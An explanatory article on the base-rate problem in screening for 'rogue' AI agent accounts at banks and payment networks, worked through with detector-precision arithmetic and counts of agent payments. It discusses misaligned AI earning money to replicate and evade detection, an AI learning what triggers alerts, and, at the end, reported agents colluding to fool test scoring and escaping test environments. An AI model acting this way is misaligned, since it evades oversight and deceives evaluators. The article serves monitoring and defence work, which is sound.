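# Base rates and false alarms in the search for rogue AI accounts among legitimate AI agents

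## What the search for rogue AI accounts involves

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task for someone by taking a series of actions, such as opening websites, filling in forms, sending messages and, if it has the means, making payments. AI agents now use banks, card networks and cryptocurrency services, some with the provider's approval and some without its knowledge. An agent account is an account or wallet through which an agent pays, buys or sells. A rogue account is an agent account that an AI system uses for purposes that no responsible person or organisation has authorised.

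To find rogue accounts, a bank or payment network would have to screen all its agent accounts, flag the suspicious ones and have people review them. If rogue accounts are very rare, nearly all the accounts that even a good detector flags will be innocent, and reviewers will spend almost all their time checking ordinary customers' shopping assistants.

### How an agent pays

The simplest way to let an agent spend money is to give it a card number or a bank password. The agent then uses the same checkout page or login screen as a person, and the bank receives its customer's credentials. Other methods leave more of a trace. Stripe, a payments company, puts agents' purchases on single-use virtual cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Mastercard wants agents to pay with a tokenised card, which replaces the customer's real card number with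 a substitute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

Agents also handle savings and investments. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) gives two examples. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which can analyse a customer's portfolio, set up a savings plan and place trades. The customer has to approve the trades, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September, can see a user's balances, transactions and holdings through Plaid, a firm that connects apps to bank accounts.

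Panellists at a banking conference said that banks had built their fraud and identity checks for humans, not for agents that use a customer's own credentials, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

### Why a misaligned AI might want an account

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. To keep running after its operators tried to stop it, such a system would need computers that they did not control, and computers cost money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists earning money as one part of "autonomous replication", a system's ability to copy itself and spread without human help. The other parts are getting computing resources, installing and maintaining the copies, and adapting to security measures.

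Cryptocurrency is especially easy to turn into computing power. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring it is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources, because it is so easy to swap for goods and services. For the same reason, some tests of self-replication check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which an uncontrolled system copies North Korea's hacking and cryptocurrency theft and uses the proceeds to finance larger projects.

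These arguments are about what a capable system would find useful, and none of them documents a system that has done it. An AI could also leave a bank nothing to find by stealing computing power instead of renting it, or by persuading a person to pay the bill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that copies that evade detection better and make money more efficiently will outcompete the rest. If that prediction and the arguments above are right, the rogue accounts that last longest would tend to be those that look most like legitimate accounts.

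### Three groups of agents under one name

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said "You don't want rogue agents" on the bank's earnings call of 13 October 2026, when he announced that it was blocking outside agents from customer accounts. The term "rogue agents" then appeared in headlines, but it covers at least three groups that pose quite different problems.

**Approved agents** work with the bank's knowledge and within limits that the bank has set. Examples include Scalable Capital's assistants and the agents in special accounts at the US broker Robinhood. According to American Banker, the Robinhood accounts keep the agent's funds separate, cap what it can do and include a kill switch.

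**Customer-authorised agents** have the customer's permission but not the bank's. For example, a customer gives an assistant their username and password and asks it to pay the bills. This breaks most banks' terms of service, which require humans to log in to their own accounts, but the agent still acts for a person who can say what they asked for. Many of the agents that banks now turn away seem to be of this kind. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

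A **rogue agent** acts for no one. It might have opened an account itself or taken over a customer's. An agent that misreads its instructions and buys the wrong flight is better described as faulty than rogue, because it is still trying to serve its customer. A thief's agent is not rogue either, because it acts for the thief. Hong cites a security group's note on a cybercrime campaign in which three AI agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. If criminals directed those agents, the campaign was fraud carried out with AI.

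The most detailed account of what banks have seen is an article on the news site Axios, *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026). It reported on 22 October that major US banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. Mills's unnamed sources said that the customer had generally handed over the login. In other cases, agents had contacted call centres or had appeared to act independently of the user's instructions.

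A bank can see what an agent does in an account but not what the customer told it to do. A customer who asked an assistant to get an overdraft fee refunded may well have authorised a call to the bank without thinking of one. The sources said many banks cannot tell whether the user is directing an agent's activity. One executive told Mills that they struggled to tell agents apart and to know whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue and gained access to the account. The bank may therefore be unable to distinguish a harmless breach of its terms from a rogue agent's access to the account.

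A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed instances of "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although people familiar with the decision said that it had begun to block third-party agents. Both can be true if the spokesperson meant agents that act for no one. The denial is only weak evidence that there are no rogue agents, since a bank that cannot distinguish them from authorised ones would not observe any even if they were there. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections that Axios reported, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

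Banks would have reasons to restrict AI agents even if every agent did exactly what its customer wanted, so the banks' restrictions don't show that they have found rogue agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) notes that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Bank of America also wants to settle who is liable for AI-authorised payments before it gives agents access to deposits.

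A company that blocks AI agents still has to detect them. JPMorgan's spokesperson told Hong that the bank's policy applies "when we detect a third-party agent", so an agent that the bank mistakes for a human gets through.

### From a score to an investigation

Banks already run large systems for finding a few bad accounts among many good ones. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires them to watch for money laundering and other crime and to report anything suspicious. A search for rogue AI accounts would probably use these systems or similar ones. The banks' systems work in six steps.

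1. **Score.** Software compares each account's activity with fixed rules, with the account's own past or with similar customers. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners, shows how a crude rule fails. A filter that catches only daily cash transactions above $10,000 misses customers who keep each one slightly below that. The more adaptive systems need a history and a peer group to compare with, and a new agent account may have little of either.

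2. **Alert.** When the activity breaks a rule or the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert. Nobody has looked at the account yet. The bank's managers choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more bad accounts at the price of more alerts. They are not free to set it wherever the workload is comfortable. FFIEC tells examiners that the volume of alerts should not depend solely on how many staff the bank happens to have.

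3. **Analyst review.** A junior analyst takes a quick look, of five to ten minutes according to Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a guide from a compliance software vendor. The analyst either clears the alert or passes it on.

4. **Case.** A senior analyst goes through the transaction history, the customer's profile and the other parties to the payments. The same guide puts this at two to eight hours. The analyst may close the case as a false positive, keep the customer under closer watch, recommend a report or end the relationship.

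5. **Suspicious activity report (SAR).** If the suspicion remains, the bank files a SAR with the US Treasury. The duty generally covers transactions that add up to $5,000 or more, where the bank suspects a crime or can find no reasonable explanation for them. The bank has 30 days from detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

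6. **Possible investigation.** Law enforcement agencies can use the report, but it may lead to nothing. A SAR records a suspicion and does not establish a crime.

Rogue accounts fit this process imperfectly. The grounds for a SAR concern crime and unexplained transactions, so a misaligned AI that rented servers with money it had earned might give a bank little to report. If its payments totaled less than $5,000, the bank would usually have no duty to file. Banks also do not have to document a decision not to file, according to guidance from NCUA (2025), the US regulator of credit unions. A bank would want records of those decisions if it later tried to work out how often its detector had been wrong.

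Even for ordinary crime, the examiners' manual accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction that passes through it.

### The reference case and three measures of error

Suppose a payment network has 10 million agent accounts, 10 of which are rogue. The base rate, the share of screened accounts that are rogue, is then one in a million. The network does a sweep, running a detector once over every account, and the detector flags 8 of the 10 rogue accounts.

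This reference case is an invented illustration. Nothing in the October reports supports 10 rogue accounts over none or 10,000. For simplicity, it treats every account that is not rogue as legitimate, including those of customers who break their bank's terms, though a real sweep would also find some thieves.

The case does not yet say how many legitimate accounts the detector flags by mistake. Suppose for the moment that it flags one in a thousand. Rounded to whole accounts, the sweep gives these counts:

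| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rogue accounts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Legitimate accounts | 10,000 | 9,989,990 | 9,999,990 |
| All accounts | 10,008 | 9,989,992 | 10,000,000 |

Three measures come out of this table, and each divides by a different total.

- **Recall** is the share of rogue accounts that the detector flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of legitimate accounts that the detector flags: 10,000 out of 9,999,990, or 0.1%.
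- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that are rogue: 8 out of 10,008, or about 0.08%.

The detector classifies 99.9% of accounts correctly, but only about one in 1,250 of the accounts it flags is rogue. Bayes' rule gives this precision for any other base rate or error rate.

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that a system flags, and people easily confuse it with the share of alerts that are false. Bankers often add to the confusion by saying that their anti-money-laundering systems produce "95% false positives", when they mean that analysts close 95 of every 100 alerts without finding anything to report.

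Suppose a bank has a million customers, nearly all of them honest, and its system flags 1,000 of them once each. If analysts clear 950, then 95% of the alerts were false, so the bank's precision is 5%. But the system has flagged fewer than one honest customer in a thousand, so its false-positive rate is about 0.1%. The false-positive rate in the table is the same, but 99.9% of the alerts there are false because the network has far fewer rogue accounts to find than the bank has suspicious customers.

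Even the 5% figure depends on analysts labeling alerts correctly, and some of the alerts they closed as false positives may have been real.

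## From error rates to the share of alerts that are real

A vendor can measure a detector's recall and false-positive rate on test accounts before any bank installs it. Reviewers care more about precision, because it determines how many innocent accounts they will review for each rogue one. Precision also depends on the base rate, so nobody can calculate it from a vendor's test results alone.

### Counting the alerts

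In the invented reference case, the detector flags 8 of the 10 rogue accounts. The number of false alerts is the false-positive rate multiplied by the roughly 10 million legitimate accounts.

| False-positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Precision | Alerts per rogue account found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100,000 | 8 | 0.008% | 12,500 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 126 |
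| 0.001% | 100 | 8 | 7.4% | 13.5 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 8 | 44% | 2.3 |

Each row has a tenth as many false alerts as the row above. Precision rises about tenfold with each step except the last, where it rises only sixfold because the 8 true alerts are now a large share of all alerts.

Accuracy, the share of all accounts that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading here. The detector in the bottom row makes 12 mistakes, 10 false alerts and 2 missed rogue accounts. A program that never flagged an account would be more accurate, because its only mistakes would be the 10 rogue accounts it missed. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) likewise warns that a model can be 99% accurate without detecting any rare events.

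### Bayes' rule

Dividing every count by 10 million gives a formula that works for a network of any size. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The chance that a randomly chosen account is both rogue and flagged is *b* × *r*. The chance that it is both legitimate and flagged is (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is therefore:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

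This is Bayes' rule, which starts from the chance that the detector flags a rogue account and gives the chance that a flagged account is rogue. For a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the top of the fraction is 0.0000008 and the bottom is about 0.0000108, which gives the 7.4% in the table.

Suppose a vendor tests a detector with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate on 1,000 rogue accounts and 1,000 legitimate ones. It flags 800 rogue accounts and one legitimate account, so its precision is 99.9%. In the reference case, where rogue accounts are much rarer, the same detector's precision is 0.08%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about tests of AI monitors, in which the share of bad cases is far larger than it would be in use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another test of such monitors, addresses this by reporting "Precision@π", the precision calculated from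 Bayes' rule with π as the base rate expected in use.

The expected base rate may be little more than a guess, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of base rates. Its example is a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of the interventions are justified. If one in 1,000 is an attack, only 8.3% are. At that lower base rate, wrongly intervening in only 0.1% of harmless interactions would bring precision back to 47.4%. A target that is ten times rarer therefore requires a false-positive rate about ten times lower to keep precision about the same.

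Precision in the reference case depends just as strongly on the number of rogue accounts. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it would be 44% if the network had 100 rogue accounts instead of 10, and 0.8% if it had one.

### The same rule in odds

Bayes' rule is easier to use in the form of odds, which compare the number of rogue accounts with the number of legitimate ones. Before the sweep, the odds that an account is rogue are 10 to 9,999,990, or about 1 to a million. An alert multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate:

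odds after an alert = odds before × (*r* / *f*)

With 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the likelihood ratio is 80,000. The odds that a flagged account is rogue are then 80,000 to a million, or 8 to 100, so 8 of every 108 flagged accounts are rogue, which is again 7.4%.

When false alerts far outnumber true ones, the odds nearly equal the precision, so *b* × *r* / *f* approximates precision well. Once the detector becomes good, the approximation is too high. For the bottom row of the table, it gives 80% instead of 44%.

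This form separates the detector's performance, which is captured by the likelihood ratio, from the rarity of the target, which sets the starting odds. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US review of lie detector tests, shows how much the starting odds matter. In its example, a test catches half of all deceptive people, and a failed result multiplies the odds of deception by a little over four. If half of a group of criminal suspects are guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are deceptive. If the same test is used to screen employees, of whom one in 1,000 is a security risk, the share is 0.4%.

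The council also considered a case similar to the search for rogue accounts, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A polygraph more accurate than any in the field, set to catch 8 of the 10, would flag about 200 innocent people for each spy it caught. Rogue accounts in the reference case are a thousand times rarer than the spies, so a detector of the same quality would flag about 200,000 innocent accounts for each rogue one it caught. The council warned against taking its exact numbers literally, because they rest on a simple model of test scores, but it expected them to be the right order of magnitude.

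It also concluded that the base rate affects the number of false positives per true positive far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. That is true over the range of polygraph accuracy it considered. But the false-positive rates in the table above differ by a factor of 10,000, and a reduction that large, if a detector could achieve it, could make up for a very low base rate.

### The highest false-positive rate for a chosen precision

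A network can also start from the precision it wants, *p*, and work out what the detector would have to achieve. Rearranging the formula gives:

highest *f* = *r* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The last part, (1 − *p*) / *p*, is the number of false alerts the network would accept for each true one. At 50% precision it equals 1, so the 8 true alerts allow 8 false ones. The detector may then flag no more than 8 in 10 million legitimate accounts.

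| Precision wanted | False alerts allowed | Highest false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 792 | 1 in 12,600 |
| 5% | 152 | 1 in 66,000 |
| 10% | 72 | 1 in 139,000 |
| 50% | 8 | 1 in 1.25 million |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 in 11 million |

The bank in the earlier money-laundering example had a precision of 5% while flagging about one honest customer in 1,000. To match that precision, the network in the reference case would need a false-positive rate about 66 times lower. The precision needed depends on what a review costs and how much harm a missed rogue account could do.

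Many operators would instead set the threshold by how many alerts their staff can review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that review capacity usually determines the false-positive rate, and the operator accepts the resulting precision. A network with enough staff to review 1,000 alerts per sweep would set its threshold to flag about one account in 10,000, and eight of the roughly 1,000 alerts would be real.

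Raising the threshold does not always bring the false-positive rate down far enough. Suppose a monitor scores accounts from 1 to 10 and gives the top score to one legitimate account in 10,000. Even the strictest threshold flags 1,000 legitimate accounts, and the only stricter setting is to flag nothing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* states the general rule that a monitor's false-positive rate cannot go below the share of harmless cases that get its highest score, unless it flags nothing at all. Reaching 50% precision on the network would require scores fine enough to separate the most suspicious account in a million from the rest.

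The false-positive rate is also an average over many kinds of legitimate account. An assistant that orders the same groceries every Friday is easy to clear, but a trading agent that moves cryptocurrency between new wallets at night is much harder to tell from a rogue one. If trading agents became a larger share of legitimate accounts, the false-positive rate would rise with no change to the detector.

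*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. When attacks made up 2% of cases, one detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", harmless cases that resemble attacks. With the study's standard mix, in which 27% of the harmless cases were hard, precision was 7.6%. If the detector caught 80% of attacks, as its threshold was meant to ensure, Bayes' rule implies that it flagged about 12% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the hard ones.

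### Why better recall hardly helps

A detector with perfect recall would flag all 10 rogue accounts instead of 8, but the two extra alerts would raise precision only slightly. Precision would rise from 0.08% to 0.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and from 44% to 50% at a rate of 0.0001%. Because recall cannot exceed 100%, raising it from 80% can increase precision by a quarter at most, while lowering the false-positive rate can increase precision a thousandfold.

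Finding two more rogue accounts could still be well worth it if they are about to do harm. But a network that finds them by lowering its threshold will usually flag more legitimate accounts too. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, imagine a company choosing between two detectors, one of which catches a tenth more attacks but raises a hundred times as many false alarms. In the reference case, starting from a false-positive rate of 0.001%, switching to that detector would catch less than one more rogue account on average and add 9,900 false alerts. Precision would drop from 7.4% to 0.09%.

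Aiming for precision alone is no better. A detector that flagged only the most blatant rogue account would have a precision of 100% but miss the other nine. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that precision is highest when the false-positive rate falls to zero, even if recall also falls towards zero.

They also object that the usual measures treat recall as fixed, although an intruder will try to break the detector's assumptions. A misaligned AI that worked out what triggers an alert could lower the detector's recall without changing the rate of false alerts.

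### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

Computer security researchers faced this problem earlier with intrusion detection systems, which read a computer network's logs and raise an alarm when activity looks like a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, not missed attacks, limited these systems. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging a positive test for it.

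Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. He assumed that:

- the site's computers write 1,000,000 log records a day;
- two intrusions happen each day;
- each intrusion affects 10 records.

So 20 in a million records are part of an intrusion, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. He then grouped the records into 100,000 "events" of 10 records each, and two of these events are intrusions.

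With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the system raises about one false alarm a day. If it catches both intrusions, two alarms in three are real. The 1999 paper prints this as "0.66%", but the words after it make clear that it means two thirds. With a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% of alarms are real. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at best 2% of alarms are real, "by which time no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

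Axelsson concluded that a useful system would need a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 per event. This figure depends on his base rate, which is 20 times that of the reference case. At the reference base rate of one in a million, a detector that just met his standard would have a precision of about 7%. To get back to the 58% precision it would have at Axelsson's base rate, with the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 2 million.

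In a longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he compared this standard with published test results. The best signature detectors, which look for traces of known attacks, came close to the standard. Anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The signature detectors' results came partly from simulated traffic, and their recall dropped sharply on new attacks. Banks have no confirmed rogue AI accounts to write signatures from, so they would probably have to rely on something closer to anomaly detection.

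### Later work on his assumptions

The base-rate arithmetic has held up. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams edit their detection rules, describes later research on security alerts as a response to this arithmetic. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) complains that researchers have forgotten it. He finds that false-positive rates had improved tenfold at best in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown faster.

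Axelsson's inputs are easier to dispute, and he called his own probabilities subjective. He assumed, for example, that attacks are rare. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, argue that this is false for networks connected to the internet if scans, which are automated probes for weak points, count as attacks. On one day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside computers made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. Gates and Taylor still accept Axelsson's point about false alarms, because even a 1% false-positive rate can produce thousands of alerts a day.

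*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses 115 million network alerts recorded at a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. About 0.01% of the alerts related to the 11 attacks that succeeded in that period. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and another 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched an event that had an innocent explanation. The system's precision was therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as real, or more than 27% if failed attempts count too.

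Banks face the same choice of definition. If a bank counted every agent that logs in with a customer's password as a hit, its base rate and precision would both rise without the bank finding any more rogue accounts.

Axelsson also had to guess how many false alarms people will tolerate. He suggested that a security officer would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false, and noted that nobody had tested this in computer security. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports such a test with 51 volunteers at a US university. They looked at simulated alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, and decided which ones to pass to a senior analyst. 50% of the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other.

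The two groups caught similar shares of the real attacks. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and only 33% of the alarms that its median member passed on were real, compared with 80% in the other group. Bayes' rule accounts for most of that gap. If a reviewer passes on 78% of real alarms and 20% of false ones, about 80% of the alarms they pass on are real when half of all alarms are false, but only about 39% are real when 86% of all alarms are false. Both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly, so the extra false alarms seem to have slowed the reviewers without making their judgment worse. But the session lasted only an hour, and 86% is a mild share of false alarms compared with the reference case, where a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes 99.9% of the alerts false.

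### What the detector judges, and how often

A false-positive rate is a rate per decision, so interpreting it requires knowing what the detector is judging each time. Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis problem" and admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by treating 10 log records as one event. If his system judged each record separately at the same false-positive rate, two thirds of its alarms would still be real, because each intrusion could set off 10 alarms. But the security officer would have 10 false alarms to investigate each day instead of one, for the same two intrusions.

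Researchers often report a false alarm rate without saying what it is a percentage of. Gates and Taylor cite a detector with reported rates of 4% and 14%, and could not tell whether those were percentages of packets, the small pieces into which networks split data, or of whole sessions. The choice of unit can greatly change the number of false alarms. Erbacher calculated that a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets would produce about 442,000 false positives an hour on a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day. He considers screening by session less of a problem. *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness* treats the choice of unit and the base-rate fallacy as the two main obstacles to measuring how well a detector works.

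For a payment network, the simplest unit is one account in one sweep. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, one sweep of the reference case gives 10 false alerts. But the network would sweep repeatedly, and if it screened every account daily, it could get up to 3,650 false alerts a year.

The number of innocent accounts in those alerts depends on whether the detector's errors are independent from one day to the next. If they are, nearly every false alert flags a different innocent account. The detector also gets another chance each day to catch the rogue accounts it missed, and will almost certainly have flagged all 10 within a week or so. At the other extreme, the detector makes the same mistakes every day, so it flags the same 10 innocent accounts all year and never finds the 2 rogue accounts it missed on the first day.

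| After a year of daily sweeps | Independent errors | Same errors every day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Innocent accounts flagged | about 3,650 | 10 |
| Rogue accounts flagged | 10 | 8 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are rogue | 0.27% | 44% |

These figures are based on the same 10 accounts staying rogue all year, and on counting each flagged account once, however many alerts it sets off. If the network closed rogue accounts as soon as it found them and errors were independent, almost all alerts after the first week would be false.

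Real errors would probably fall between the two extremes. If a detector runs daily on the last 90 days of activity, consecutive runs share 89 days of data, so many of its alerts would be repeats. The network could save work by ignoring accounts that a reviewer had already cleared, but a rogue account cleared by mistake would then be ignored too.

Screening each payment multiplies the number of decisions again. Suppose every account makes 20 payments a day, and the detector wrongly flags one legitimate payment in a million. The network handles 200 million payments a day, so the detector raises 200 false alerts instead of 10. To get back to 10, the detector would need a false-positive rate of one in 20 million per payment.

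A rogue account also has 20 chances a day to be caught. Even if the detector flags only 10% of rogue payments, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of the 20, provided its errors are independent. In one day it would flag about 9 of the 10 rogue accounts and 200 innocent ones, so its precision per account would be about 4%. The daily sweep had a precision of 44% with the same false-positive rate of one in a million.

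A single payment also contains less information than an account's whole history, so a low false-positive rate may be harder to reach. But judging payments one at a time lets the network stop a suspicious payment before the money leaves.

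## How many agent accounts there are, and how many might be rogue

The base rate is the share of agent accounts that are rogue. Published figures put loose limits on the total number of agent accounts, but the number of rogue ones is still a guess.

### Accounts, sessions and payments

Few published figures give the number of agent accounts. Most give the number of payments, and some give the number of users. An agent that orders coffee for a customer every morning makes about 30 payments a month from one account, over 30 sessions (a session is one run of an agent on one task). An agent that pays a fraction of a cent for each share price it looks up could make thousands of payments in a single session. A million agent payments could therefore come from a million accounts or from a few hundred.

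The card networks have disclosed little about how many purchases agents make. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not say how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that agents' purchases would remain "very small" compared with the rest of the business over the coming year. Visa sells services for such purchases, so it has no obvious reason to play them down. In July, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, and in 0.2% by value. If that is right, the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase. The estimate does not include a number of accounts.

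Visa has 5.2 billion payment credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). If customers let agents use one in every 520 of them, Visa alone would have 10 million agent accounts. That share is hypothetical, and Visa has not said what the real share is.

The largest figure comes from the Chinese payment company Alipay. It said its AI Pay service passed 100 million users in February 2026 and handled more than 120 million transactions in one week around Chinese New Year, according to PYMNTS's *Alipay's AI Payment and Health Apps Top 100 Million Users* (2026). By late May the service had recorded 300 million transactions, according to FashionUnited's *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure* (2026). That one week accounted for about 40% of the total, and the average user had made no more than three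 transactions. Many users may have made one purchase through a chatbot and never used the service again. The figures also come from the seller and count people who have used a feature, which is a much looser test than having an account that an agent runs.

### Payments on public blockchains

Payments in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar, are easier to track. Many payments between programs use x402, a protocol that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed. When a program requests data from a website, the site replies with a price, and the program signs a payment authorisation. Another company, called the facilitator, covers the network fee and records the payment on a public blockchain, where anyone can count the payments and the wallets that made them.

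Some of these counts come from companies with a product to sell. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* repeats a claim by Coinbase. Visa paid for the study *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026). Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026) uses data from TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis. The other two counts in the table come from academic researchers, in Ling, Zhou and colleagues' *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) and Jin, Wu and colleagues' *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026). Base, Solana and Polygon are blockchains.

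| Source | Coverage | Payments | Paying wallets |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coinbase, in Splunk | First year of x402 | over 169 million | 590,000 |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026, without known test payments and self-dealing | 109.6 million | not given |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | 198.9 million | not given |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | 491,587 |
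| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | 16,892 |

The totals are hard to reconcile. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports a count for Base up to the end of September by Chainalysis, another analytics company. That count is only 1.8 million higher than Ling and colleagues' total up to late June, although Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million payments in a single month between those dates. The counts presumably differ in which transfers they treat as x402 payments.

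A bigger problem is that the payments are easy to fake. Because the facilitator covers the fee, someone who controls both wallets in a payment can send the same money between them millions of times at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues traced where the wallets on Base got their money and where it went next. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. In another 64%, the payer and the recipient belonged to the same group of linked wallets. Only 15% reached a wallet outside any group the researchers could identify.

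The 64% may include some real customers, because a company that manages its customers' agent wallets will also fund them all from one place. But there are far fewer independent users than wallets. The top 112 wallets make up half of all payments, while the top three operators make up half when wallets are grouped by operator.

A paying wallet may not belong to an AI agent, because, as Hodge points out, an ordinary script on a timer leaves the same record. After removing self-payments and other suspect flows, he applied two tests to the remaining $25.6 million. The looser test accepted any payer whose payments were small and varied in amount. The stricter one also required months of activity and either a public registration or more than one seller. By these tests, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the money came from agents. Hodge acknowledges that these figures may be too low, because an agent that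 buys one service repeatedly at a fixed price looks like a script. They are also shares of the money, so they can't be used to estimate how many wallets belong to agents.

Public registers don't give a reliable count of agents either. Under a standard called ERC-8004, anyone can record an AI agent's identity on a blockchain. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 such identities on 3 August 2026. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that by mid-May, only 27% of those on Base and 29% of those on Ethereum had a valid registration file. The share was 83% on BNB Smart Chain, where registrations rose from 90,000 in May to 238,000 in August. Yet by August, BNB Smart Chain had only about one reputation entry for every 20 registered agents, while Base had ten entries per agent, so much of the growth on BNB Smart Chain may have been in agents that nobody used.

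### Which accounts belong in the count

The figures for accounts and users range from about 17,000 wallets that paid through one protocol in one month to 100 million people who have used one app. The reference case uses 10 million, which lies between them but which nobody has measured. Any one bank could have far fewer.

Unused accounts matter less than these ranges suggest. Suppose the network in the reference case adds a million agent accounts that never make a payment. The base rate falls by about 9%, but the false-positive rate falls by the same proportion, because a detector that looks for suspicious payments will not flag accounts that make no payments. The network gets the same alerts, with the same precision.

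The false-positive rate and the number of accounts have to cover the same accounts. If a bank measures a false-positive rate of 0.1% on active accounts and multiplies it by 10 million accounts, half of them unused, it will expect 10,000 false alerts and get 5,000. An operator could make the opposite mistake by testing a detector on a register full of unused identities, because the measured false-positive rate would be lower than the rate for real customers' agents.

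### What would count as a rogue account

Many AI systems would count as rogue if cheating on a test were enough. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill exchanged messages about how to fool the test's scoring, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic had also reported agents escaping from their test environments to cheat.

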